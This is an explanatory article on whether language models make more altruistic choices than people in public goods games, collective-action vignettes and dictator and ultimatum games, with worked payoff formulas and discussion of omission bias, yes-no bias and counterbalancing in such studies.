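# Excess altruism of language models in collective-action and public-goods dilemmas

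## Social dilemmas, altruism, and how language models are made to choose

In a social dilemma, each person gains by not cooperating, but everyone is worse off if nobody cooperates. Economists and psychologists have studied these dilemmas for decades by having people play simple games, often for real money. More recently, researchers have had large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same games. Several found that the models chose the cooperative or self-sacrificing option more often than people did.

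An *altruistic choice* lowers the chooser's own payoff and raises someone else's. The term implies nothing about motive, so it can be applied to a computer program without assuming why the program made the choice. A model shows *excess altruism* when it makes altruistic choices more often, or in larger amounts, than a stated group of people in the same task. That group and the conditions it faced are the *human baseline*, and a model can show excess altruism relative to one baseline but not another.

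### The games

Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, defined a social dilemma by two conditions. Each individual earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect. One of his examples is a pollution alert in Eugene, Oregon, when the authorities ask residents to leave their cars at home. A single car makes no noticeable difference to the air, so each resident does better by driving, but if everyone drives, all are worse off than if they had cycled. Let D(k) be what a defector earns and C(k) what a cooperator earns when k of N players cooperate. The conditions are then D(k) > C(k + 1) for every k from 0 to N − 1, and D(0) < C(N).

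The *prisoner's dilemma* is the two-player case. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) gave three language models a version in which each player earns 6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator earns nothing. A player therefore gains 4 by defecting if the other cooperates and 2 if the other defects, but if both defect, each earns 2 instead of the 6 they would have earned by both cooperating.

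In a *public goods game*, each player holds some tokens and decides how many to put in a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and shares it equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. Contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor with fewer tokens than contributing nothing would. Taking a share without contributing is called *free-riding*.

In a *shared-resource dilemma*, players instead draw from a common stock. The best-known case is the ecologist Garrett Hardin's pasture, open to every herdsman. In Dawes's numerical version, ten bulls graze there and weigh 1,000 pounds each, and adding an eleventh would reduce every animal's weight to 900 pounds. A herdsman with one bull who adds another would then own 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, while the total on the pasture would fall from 10,000 pounds to 9,900. In many experiments, the stock regrows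 between rounds by an amount that depends on how much the players leave.

Researchers also use two bargaining games that are not social dilemmas. In the *dictator game*, one player divides a sum with another who has no say, so anything she gives away is altruistic. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. An offer of half is harder to interpret in this game, because a proposer who cares only about her own money might offer half to avoid rejection.

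### The price of a contribution

Suppose four players hold 20 tokens each and can contribute them to a pool, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and splits equally. Each contributed token then returns 0.4 tokens to every player. This figure, the multiplier divided by the group size, is the *marginal per-capita return* (m). *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) uses the same value in its main simulations with language models. Each player ends with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If one player keeps her 20 tokens while the other three contribute everything, she ends with 44 and each of them ends with 24.

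A player who contributes one token gets 0.4 back, a net loss of 0.6, while the other three players gain 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total. Contributing is therefore worthwhile only for a player who values another player's token at more than half of one of her own.

Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, put this in general form. In their model a player's utility is her own payoff plus a weight, a, times the sum of everyone else's payoffs. Leaving aside any pleasure in giving for its own sake, one contributed token changes her utility by

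m − 1 + a(N − 1)m

and she gains by contributing when that quantity is above zero, which means when

a > (1 − m) / ((N − 1)m).

With m = 0.4 and N = 4, the threshold is 0.6 / 1.2, or 0.5. The game is a social dilemma only when m lies between 1/N and 1. As m rises across that range, the threshold falls from 1 to 0, so contributing never requires a player to care more about a stranger than about herself.

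Researchers have given models public goods games at very different prices. Huynh and colleagues had three models at a time play with multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, used groups of ten, and *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) used pairs. Applied to a single round of each, the formula gives these thresholds:

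| Game | Players | Multiplier | m | Weight on others needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Huynh and colleagues, weakest incentive | 3 | 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Huynh and colleagues, strongest incentive | 3 | 2.9 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Hu and colleagues | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* | 2 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

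A model that contributes at a multiplier of 2.9 gives up almost nothing, but if it contributes at 1.1 out of concern for the others, it must weight their payoffs almost as heavily as its own. A contribution rate is therefore nearly meaningless as a measure of generosity without the group size and the multiplier.

Dawes remarked that few people would choose $500 for themselves and nothing for a friend over $498 each. That preference requires a weight of only about 0.004 on the friend's payoff. In *Private costs and public benefits*, Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) estimated the weight from the choices of 32 American undergraduates in ten public goods games. The average was about 0.10, which means a typical student would give up 10 cents so that someone else gained a dollar. Individual estimates ranged from about −0.5, which means paying to make others poorer, to nearly 0.5. At 0.10, a player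 in the worked example should contribute nothing. People do contribute in games of this kind, so either some of them weigh others' payoffs far more heavily than the average, or they contribute for reasons other than altruism.

### Other routes to the same choice

Dawes distinguished payoffs from utilities. The rules of a game fix the payoffs, but a player may also care about other things, in which case the dilemma may disappear for that player. In a handbook survey of the economics of giving, Fehr and Schmidt (2006) treat altruism, dislike of unequal outcomes and reciprocity as separate families of theory because they lead to different predictions.

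A player in the four-person game who contributes all 20 of her tokens may be an altruist in the sense of the formula, with a weight on others above 0.5. She may also be acting in her own interest, because if more rounds remain, a generous start can draw contributions from the others that repay her later. Dawes called this kind of motive tactical, and Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014) note that rational actors cooperate in a dilemma only when it is part of a larger game of this sort. The clearest example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can punish the other's last move with the next one. Dawes thought it a poor model of social dilemmas in general, partly for that reason.

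Or she expects the other three to contribute and wants to do her part. This is *conditional cooperation*, which means cooperating only as long as others do. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, classed half of their subjects as conditional cooperators. Conditional cooperation is related to *reciprocity*, the habit of answering kindness with kindness and hostility with hostility. *Why social preferences matter* stresses that reciprocity differs from strategic cooperation, because the reciprocator responds in kind even when she can expect no material gain.

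She may dislike unequal shares. If the others have contributed everything, each token she holds back earns her 0.6 and puts her one token further ahead of each of them, and she may dislike that lead more than she values the money. Or she may follow a rule that one ought to contribute, without considering who gains how much. Dawes wrote of people who cooperate because they are not "the kind of people" who profit at others' expense. She may also have misread the instructions.

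A single contribution of 20 tokens doesn't show which of these motives the player had, but changing the game can help tell them apart. The investor has no reason to give if she plays only once, with strangers. Goeree and colleagues chose one-shot games partly to keep reciprocity and strategy out of their data. If the player learns that the others have given nothing, the conditional cooperator stops giving, and so does the player who dislikes inequality, who would otherwise end with 8 tokens while the others had 28 each. The altruist in the formula keeps giving, because each token she contributes still produces 1.2 for the others. Enlarging the group at a fixed m gives the altruist more reason to contribute, but gives no reason to react to someone who follows a rule or gets a "warm glow" from giving. Anderson and colleagues point to experiments with m at 0.3 in which average contributions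 rose from 6 to 23 to 58 percent as groups grew from 4 to 10 to 40 people, which looks like altruism. However, the same data showed no such effect at m = 0.75.

### How a model takes part

A language model has no money of its own and works by continuing text, so the researcher writes the rules of the game into a *prompt* and reads the model's choice from its reply. A typical prompt from *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pool shared by four participants, states the endowment and the multiplier, and asks for a single whole number as the contribution. In a repeated game, a program keeps track of choices and payoffs. Huynh and colleagues' software gives each model the rules, the round number and the full record of earlier rounds, converts the written answer to "contribute" or "keep", computes the payoffs and builds the next prompt.

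A model's reply can differ from one run to the next because the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and the software draws from those probabilities. Researchers therefore repeat the question; Huynh and colleagues ran every public goods condition ten times. Hu and colleagues instead set the *temperature*, which controls this randomness, to zero, so that the model gives its most likely answer. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes the average gift directly from the probabilities of the ten most likely next pieces of text, keeping only those that are valid amounts. With any of these methods, a hundred answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from a hundred people, because their spread reflects one system's probabilities for the next piece of text rather than differences in how much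 weight people give to others.

A language model's choices depend heavily on whether it is prompted to choose for itself or to play a character. Zhang and colleagues tested both in the dictator game with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. With no character in the prompt, the model gave away 46.4 percent of the money on average, compared with roughly 28 percent for people in earlier experiments. It gave 22.1 percent when told to play "a selfish decision maker" and 49.1 percent when told to play "a generous decision maker", which was only slightly more than it gave with no character.

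A prompt can also ask a model to predict what other players will do. The prediction can be right or wrong, and it need not match the model's own choice. In every round, Hu and colleagues asked the model to forecast the others' average contribution and to choose its own contribution, and they treated the difference as a sign of preference. A model that expects the others to give 60 percent but gives 40 percent itself is free-riding relative to its own forecast, even though 40 percent might look generous by itself.

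The last option is to ask the model for advice on how much a person should contribute. If the answer is generous, the person who follows it bears the cost. By the definition above, the recommendation is not an altruistic choice by the model, since the model has no payoff in the game, even a notional one. Studies that mix these kinds of question can easily get different results without contradicting each other.

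### Base, fine-tuned and reasoning models

Models also differ in how their developers trained them. A *base model* has been trained only to predict text, using a very large collection of it. Given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, as if completing an exam paper. A *fine-tuned model* is a base model trained further, usually on human ratings of its answers, to be a helpful and harmless assistant. Zhang and colleagues' Llama model is fine-tuned, as the word "Instruct" in its name indicates. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version is one way to look for the source of generosity. If the base model already gives half away, the later training cannot be the whole cause.

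A *reasoning model* has had additional training to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) separates such models from "traditional" ones in its public goods experiments. A model that writes out its reasons is not necessarily a reasoning model. GPT-4.1, an ordinary fine-tuned model from OpenAI, explained each of its contributions in Hu and colleagues' games because it was prompted to.

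## Moral vignettes that set self-interest against the common good

A vignette is a short story that ends with a question about what to do. A researcher might describe a drought and ask whether the reader would cut back on water. Vignettes are closer to everyday decisions than token games are, and they suit language models because they consist only of text. The main evidence that models answer them more altruistically than people comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*). Only the first of its four studies has a result on altruism. The other three examine two effects of wording, both of which affect how to interpret that result.

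### Nine collective action problems

In Study 1, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 from Anthropic and Llama 3.1-Instruct from Meta. Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set the better overall outcome against a moral rule, including one about medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems, in which the chooser's own interest conflicts with the greater good. In the PsyPost article *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, Dolan (2025) mentions saving water in a drought, donating to people in greater need and helping a competitor. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes another vignette, in which someone must decide whether to quit a job that she hates but that helps a lot of people.

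These stories don't all have the same structure. The drought is a social dilemma in Dawes's sense, much like his pollution alert. Donating to someone poorer is more like a dictator game, because the donor gets nothing back even if everybody donates. The woman who stays in her job makes an altruistic choice, but nothing in the story implies that she would be better off if everyone did the same. The drought story gives no marginal per-capita return, so readers can't calculate how much a person must care about others for saving water to be worth it to her. The rate of altruistic choice therefore means little without the human rate for the same stories.

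According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it required action or inaction. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25 percent of the time on average when it required only inaction. That average covers four models, so none of them can have chosen it less than 97 percent of the time. If the two kinds of problem count equally, the models chose the altruistic option about 75 percent of the time overall, compared with about 50 percent for people.

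Cheung and colleagues' preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 and also compares them with 285 people. It reports a difference in the same direction, so the finding apparently did not depend on a particular release of each model. It is not an independent replication, because the same team used the same design.

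Cheung and colleagues prompted the models either to advise someone facing the dilemma or to emulate a research participant, so the models did not choose for themselves in either version. A model gives up nothing when it advises someone else. A model that emulates a participant is in effect predicting what a person would say, and if people are split evenly while the model picks the altruistic option 99 times in 100, its prediction is off by nearly 50 percentage points. Study 1 is therefore direct evidence that the models give generous advice and overestimate people's altruism, but only indirect evidence about what they would do with payoffs of their own. The human participants were also answering hypothetical questions, and their answers may not predict how they would act.

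### Inaction and the word "no"

The gap between 50 and 99.25 percent suggests that the models' apparent altruism may partly be a preference for inaction. People often judge harm they cause by acting more harshly than equal harm they allow by doing nothing, and so prefer to do nothing, a tendency psychologists call *omission bias*. In the 13 moral dilemmas, the models leaned towards inaction even more than people did. If they also lean that way in the collective action problems, they will look altruistic whenever the altruistic option is to do nothing.

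In Study 2, with 474 people and a preregistered analysis plan, Cheung and colleagues reworded the moral dilemmas so that the same decision was sometimes the "yes" answer and sometimes the "no" answer. They found the omission bias again. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question was (the *yes-no bias*), so their advice could flip with the wording. People did not show this bias.

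Study 3, also preregistered, had 491 participants and used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models showed both biases again. 404 Media reports that the average difference between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models.

The same article gives an example of how a bias towards "no" can distort a model's apparent altruism. Your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. When asked whether it would leave the meeting to help, a model that tends to say "no" chooses not to help. When asked whether it would stay in the meeting rather than help, it says "no" again, which now means leaving the call to help the roommate. A researcher who asked only the first question would call the model selfish, and one who asked only the second would call it altruistic.

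### Four wordings of one vignette

The remedy is *counterbalancing*, which means presenting the same decision in every combination of the features that might distort the answer. In the roommate story, the researcher needs to vary whether helping requires a change of course and whether the helpful answer is "yes" or "no". To make helping the inaction, 404 Media changes when the meeting starts. It has not begun when your roommate asks for help, and you are already sitting beside her, so you help by staying where you are.

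Suppose an imaginary model would help half the time if nothing pulled it either way, and then give it three tendencies: 10 percentage points towards helping, 20 towards inaction and 15 towards "no". If the tendencies simply add up, the model helps at these rates:

| Situation | Question | Helping requires | Helpful answer | Imaginary model helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are on the call | Do you leave to help? | action | yes | 25% |
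| You are on the call | Do you stay on the call rather than help? | action | no | 55% |
| You are with your roommate | Do you stay and help? | inaction | yes | 65% |
| You are with your roommate | Do you go to the meeting? | inaction | no | 95% |

A study that used only the last wording would report an almost perfect altruist, and one that used only the first would report a model far more selfish than a person who helps half the time. With all four, the tendencies can be pulled apart. Let h be the lean towards helping, r the lean towards refraining from action and w the lean towards the word "no". Each rate is then

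50% + h ± r ± w

with a plus sign for r where helping requires inaction, and a plus sign for w where the helpful answer is "no". The average of all four rates is 60 percent, because r and w cancel out, so h is 10 points. The two inaction wordings average 80 percent and the two action wordings 40, and half of that difference gives r = 20. The two "no" wordings average 75 percent and the two "yes" wordings 45, so w = 15. Excess altruism is then the amount by which the model's h exceeds the h of the people who answered the same four questions.

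Changing which option counts as inaction changes the story itself, unlike swapping "yes" and "no". Someone who walks out of a meeting lets down the other participants in a way that someone who never joins may not, so a model's answer could reasonably differ between the two cases. Part of any measured r may therefore come from the change in the story's facts.

A preference for inaction cannot by itself explain the models' altruistic choices in Study 1, which included collective action problems where altruism meant acting and others where it meant refraining. The models chose the altruistic option 99.25 percent of the time when it meant doing nothing. If they had been drawn only to inaction, they should have chosen the altruistic option 0.75 percent of the time when it meant acting. They chose it about 50 percent of the time, so something also drew them towards altruism.

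Under the additive formula, ignoring w, the two figures imply that the models lean about 25 points towards altruism and equally far towards inaction. These leans cancelled out when altruism required action, so the models happened to match people, but they added up to a 49-point excess over people when altruism required only inaction. On this reading, inaction bias accounts for half of that excess.

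But two numbers aren't enough to establish that the tendencies add up. The models might treat sacrifice much as people do, except that they always endorse it when it requires no change. That would produce the same two figures, but it would be odd to call it a general lean towards altruism.

The estimate also assumes that the stories in the two groups are comparable. At least some of the moral dilemmas come in matched pairs. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), which reuses Cheung and colleagues' materials, lists both an action and an omission version for six of the thirteen stories. If the collective action problems were not paired in the same way, the gap between 50 and 99.25 percent also includes the effect of any other differences between the stories. People split roughly evenly in both groups, which is mildly reassuring, but a story that divides people evenly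 may not divide models evenly.

The altruism result also leaves open whether the models were biased towards answering "no". Cheung and colleagues demonstrated this bias in Study 2, for moral dilemmas, after they had collected the altruism result. They counterbalanced action and inaction in the collective action problems, but there is no evidence that this removed the effect of "no". 404 Media illustrates the models' 99.25 percent rate with the question "do you stay?", about a hated job, where the altruistic answer is "yes". A bias towards "no" would have lowered the rate with that wording and raised it with "do you quit?". Staying in the job is inaction under both wordings, so comparing them could reveal a bias towards "no" but not one towards inaction.

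There were also only nine collective action problems. Asking a model the same question a thousand times gives a precise estimate of its answer, but does not show how it would answer a tenth problem. Huang made 1.35 million calls to models but based his margins of error on the number of dilemmas, which was at most eighteen per comparison. A similar calculation for the collective action problems would use at most nine.

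### Answer labels, printed order and newer models

Besides the words "yes" and "no", other incidental features of a question can change a model's answer. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined earlier work that had compared models' moral judgements with people's. They found that answers shifted when they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and that the way earlier researchers had presented the options had biased the results. They concluded that the earlier findings "cannot be upheld". Their paper came out two months before Cheung and colleagues' and was not about that work, but the same concern applies. If the altruistic option always comes first or always has the same label, researchers can't tell a preference for altruism from a preference for that position or label.

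Models also lean towards "no" outside moral questions. When surveying people, researchers usually worry about acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever the questioner puts forward. Braun (2025) tested language models for this habit in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* and instead found a bias towards "no", whether "no" expressed agreement or disagreement. In English, switching from neutral A/B options to a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to option B by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. Braun cautions that the models were from an earlier generation.

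Huang tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations, on twenty dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' moral set. He pointed out that an ordinary yes/no question combines three things: the decision, the word that expresses it and that word's position in the list of permitted answers. He varied them independently and measured the effect of each on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no effect.

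Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest overall bias, −0.91, of which −0.70 was a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 a pull towards whichever answer came last. With reasoning on, the total was 0.70 closer to zero. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased at −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, he found a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative answer, whether the question asked if the model approved of a course of action or opposed it. He had reversed the question by changing only the verb, from "approve" to "oppose". When he rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, the effect fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

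Whether a yes/no question tilts a model towards "yes" or "no", and how far, varies from model to model and with the amount of reasoning. The tilt towards "no" in Cheung and colleagues' results can therefore no longer be assumed. A vignette that made Claude 3.5 look too altruistic because the generous answer was "no" might make a newer model look too selfish.

Huang also replaced fixed answers with free responses, letting the models state their decisions in their own words and having a second model classify them. The models committed to one course of action in 97.5 percent of cases, and two different classifying models agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers that both scored. The decisions also correlated strongly (about 0.87) with the same models' ratings on numerical scales. For a collective action vignette, this method would remove the effects of "no", of labels and of printed order, but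 not omission bias, because what happens if nobody acts is part of the story.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive study of omission bias since Cheung and colleagues. Lee and colleagues objected that thirteen moral dilemmas and a handful of models were too few for reliable estimates, so they built 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend can put a badly injured deer out of its misery. He waits for your instruction in the first version, and in the second he will go ahead unless you stop him. Lee and colleagues count it as omission bias if a model answers "no" both times, neither telling him to proceed nor stopping him, because it has chosen inaction twice with opposite results for the deer.

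Rates of omission bias across eight models ran from 6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent for the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1's rate was 49 percent with 8 billion parameters and 11 percent with 70 billion. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the opposite bias, choosing action in both versions of 23 percent of the pairs. If omission bias varies this much, two equally altruistic models could produce very different results in a vignette that isn't counterbalanced.

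Lee and colleagues kept only the scenarios on which simulated followers of different ethical theories disagreed, so these rates don't estimate how common the bias is in moral questions generally. The average rate was about 30 percent in that selection, compared with 17 percent in a random sample from the full pool. The design also confounds omission bias with a tendency to answer "no". Inaction is the "no" answer in both versions of every scenario, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100 percent for omission bias even if it had no bias against acting. The deer story would need two more wordings, as the roommate story has, to distinguish omission bias from that tendency.

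Neither Huang nor Lee and colleagues included the nine collective action problems, so their work casts some doubt on the method of Study 1 but does not test its conclusion about altruism. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) also studies the conflict between morality and self-interest, but it has models act as agents in morally charged social dilemmas, so it is not a replication either.

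### Where the biases came from

In Study 4, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the two biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version Meta fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases.

Centaur is fine-tuned too, so further training alone cannot produce these biases. They seem to depend on what the training rewards. Maier told Dolan that efforts to align the model for use as a chatbot "induced the biases documented in our paper". The paper's abstract makes the weaker claim that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning for chatbots, which is about as much as a comparison within one family of models can support. Another possibility is that the base model shows neither bias because it answers at random,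 choosing inaction half the time and "no" half the time. Ruling this out would require showing that its answers followed the content of the dilemmas.

Cheung and colleagues present Study 4 as a test of omission bias and yes-no bias, not of altruism. Dolan reports their suggestion that the models' altruism could also result from fine-tuning for helpfulness and harm avoidance, but this is an inference that needs evidence from other experiments. Researchers could test it by giving the same three versions of Llama the nine collective action problems. If the rough figures from Study 1 hold for Llama, and chatbot training creates the bias towards inaction but the base model is already altruistic, the base model should choose the altruistic option about 75 percent of the time, whether or not it requires action. If training creates both, the base model should choose it about 50 percent of the time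 in each case, like the people in the sample.

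## One-shot sharing in the dictator and ultimatum games

Unlike Cheung and colleagues' vignettes, the dictator and ultimatum games put an explicit price on kindness. Every dollar that goes to the other player costs the chooser a dollar. Researchers usually have strangers play once, so nobody can repay a gift or earn a reputation by making one. In the ultimatum game, though, a player may make a generous offer partly to avoid rejection. If a player gives $30 of $100 as a dictator but offers $45 when the other player can refuse, that is probably the reason for the extra $15.

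*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists altruism, fairness norms and concern for one's self-image as common explanations for giving in the dictator game. Altruism is a less convincing explanation than it first appears when the gift is exactly half.

### Why an equal split is weak evidence

Suppose the chooser keeps x, the other player gets y, and the chooser dislikes being ahead. A simple utility function for her is

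u = x − b(x − y) when x is at least y,

where b measures how much each dollar of her lead bothers her. This is one half of a formula that Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999. The other half subtracts a penalty when she is behind. If she hands over a dollar, she loses that dollar but narrows the gap by two, so her utility changes by 2b − 1. With b below 0.5 she keeps everything. With b above 0.5 she gives until the shares are equal and then stops, because another dollar would leave her both poorer and behind.

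An altruist who puts a fixed weight a on the other player's payoff has utility x + ay, where x is her own payoff and y is the other player's. Giving away a dollar changes her utility by a − 1, so she gives nothing if a is below 1 and everything if a is above 1. Goeree and colleagues estimated an average weight of 0.10 for students, which predicts a gift of zero. An even split is never her single best choice, since at a weight of exactly 1 she is indifferent between all divisions.

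That conclusion depends on every dollar being worth the same. If extra dollars matter less the more one has, an altruist may share. For example, suppose she keeps x, gives y and maximizes ln x + a ln y, where a is the weight she puts on the recipient's payoff. She then gives away a/(1 + a) of the money, so a weight of 0.39 leads her to give 28 percent, about the human average. She would still give half only if she cared about a stranger as much as about herself.

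A player can also give half without any concern for the other's payoff. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a model in which people dislike departing from the norm of an equal split, and those more inclined to follow rules dislike it more. A player may also pick 50 because it is the obvious number. Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, try to separate such explanations by multiplying whatever the dictator gives. Suppose she has $100 and the recipient gets three dollars for every dollar she gives up. A player drawn to the number 50 still gives $50. A player with b above 0.5 gives $25, because both then have $75. An altruist who puts a weight above one third on the recipient's payoff gives all $100.

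In an early study, Brookins and DeBacker (2023) found that GPT-3.5 tended to give half in a standard dictator game and interpreted this as fairness. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but when a newer model gives half, it is still unclear whether that reflects fairness.

### Six models as proposers

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play the ultimatum game for $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The proposer was either the model itself or a person who had asked the model for advice, and the responder was either a person or another AI. This gave 16 combinations of stake, proposer and responder for each model. The short prompts stated the sum and what would happen if the other player declined. The model had to reply with a rationale for its proposal and two amounts, one to "keep" and one to "distribute". Araujo and Uhlig discarded replies in which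 the two amounts did not add up to the total.

They report 50 runs for each combination, after starting with 100 and finding little variation. Fifty runs would produce at most 800 answers per model, but five of the models have between 1,200 and 1,600 usable answers.

In a second experiment, they asked the models for the lowest share a responder should accept. The averages, with the effect on offers of multiplying the stake by ten, were:

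| Model | Share offered | Change per tenfold stake | Lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | none detectable | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 points | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33.1% | −5.1 points | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9.3 points | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 points | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13.2 points | 36.3% |

Human proposers offer slightly more than 40 percent on average, and their most common offer is half. Two models offer far more than people do, one offers about the same and three offer less.

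These averages combine prompts that produce very different offers. In a regression that adjusts for the stake and the type of player, Llama 3.3 70B offers another AI about 92 percent of $10 when it plays for itself and about 20 percent when it advises a person. DeepSeek's offers fall by 13 percentage points when it advises, GPT-5 mini's by 10 and the small Llama's by 5, while Gemma's and Mistral's barely change. Four of the models offer more to a person than to an AI, while Gemma offers 24 points less.

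A fuller regression also lets the effect of the stake differ between types of player. In this regression, the DeepSeek model's behaviour looks fairly orderly. When it plays for itself, it offers a person about half at every stake, but its offer to another AI drops from 54 percent of $10 to 6 percent of $10,000. Gemma's behaviour is harder to understand. When it advises a person who faces an AI, the fitted offer rises from roughly nothing at $10 to 86 percent at $10,000, which none of the preferences described above would produce.

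### Money left on the table

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much of their possible earnings proposers gave up by making these offers. They assumed that a human responder accepts any offer of at least 25 percent, and that an AI responder accepts any offer of at least the average share that the same model had demanded as a responder. The most a proposer can earn is what remains after offering that minimum, which is $75 when splitting $100 with a human. A proposer who offers half keeps $50 and forgoes a third of the maximum, while one who offers $10 is rejected and earns nothing.

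When the models played for themselves against another AI, Llama 3.3 70B gave up 96 percent of the maximum, Gemma 65, the small Llama 47, DeepSeek 28, Mistral 11 and GPT-5 mini 8.

A proposer can lose even more by offering too little than by offering too much, so these figures don't measure generosity. GPT-5 mini's loss rises from 8 to 60 percent when the responder is a person. In the fitted results, it offers people only about 17 percent of $10, and the calculation treats any offer under 25 percent as rejected. When GPT-5 mini advises a person who faces another person, the loss reaches 92 percent, although its offers are close to zero. Araujo and Uhlig report that models generally forgo more against people, and see this as a possible sign that training has over-corrected them. For GPT-5 mini, the 25 percent assumption is the more likely cause.

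### Offers above half

In some combinations, models gave away well over half, which Araujo and Uhlig call an "altruistic mode". These offers are more interesting than equal splits because neither dislike of inequality nor a norm of equal shares can explain them. A sensible fear of rejection can't explain them either, since a responder who refuses to be treated worse than the proposer will still accept half. Only a responder who insists on coming out ahead would require more, and none of the six models demanded more than half on average. Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI 92 percent of $10, though it would have accepted 10 percent itself.

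The models still often cite fear of rejection in their written rationales. In one, Mistral advises a person to keep $1 and give an AI $9, reasoning that this makes acceptance likely without leaving the person destitute. The model is trying to protect the proposer's payoff but does it badly. If that is typical, a large offer in the ultimatum game is weak evidence of what the model would give when nobody can refuse.

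Araujo and Uhlig conclude from the rationales that the most generous answers are not errors. That seems inconsistent with their own warning that a stated rationale doesn't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer. Some near-total giveaways may be misreadings of the prompt. In the fuller regression, Llama 3.3 70B gives another AI about 92 percent of $10 when playing for itself, but recommends giving about 7 percent when advising a person. These figures add up to almost 100, as they would if the model was choosing to keep about 92 percent both times but confused "keep" with "distribute" in one of the prompts. This may be a coincidence, and Mistral's $9 offer is clearly not such a mix-up, since its rationale specifies who gets what. Still, researchers should check that the model can state how much each player ends up with before they call the 92 percent altruism.

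The two models with the highest average offers are also the smallest, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B dates from 2023. GPT-5 mini, the newest of the six, offers the least. Six models are too few to separate the effect of age from that of size or the developer's methods, but the results don't support the idea that extreme generosity is typical of current systems.

Araujo and Uhlig think the altruistic mode probably comes from training on human feedback, which rewards polite and helpful answers. Llama 3.3 70B fits this explanation. It gives way to others when it plays for itself and looks after the user's money when it advises, as a helpful assistant might well do. The small Llama fits less well, because in the fuller regression it advises a person to give all of a $10 pie to an AI, which helps no user. The explanation must also cover GPT-5 mini, which is an assistant too. Araujo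 and Uhlig did not compare any model with its base version, so the link to training remains a conjecture.

### Dictator games with no threat of rejection

Language models also give generously in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, so clumsy bargaining alone does not explain their large ultimatum offers. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the dictator game in ten neutral wordings, ten times each, and then varied the amount, the unit and the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before the user's question. Most models usually split the money equally. When they departed from half, they tended to give more, and Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B frequently gave away most of it. Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception and kept more for itself than the others did.

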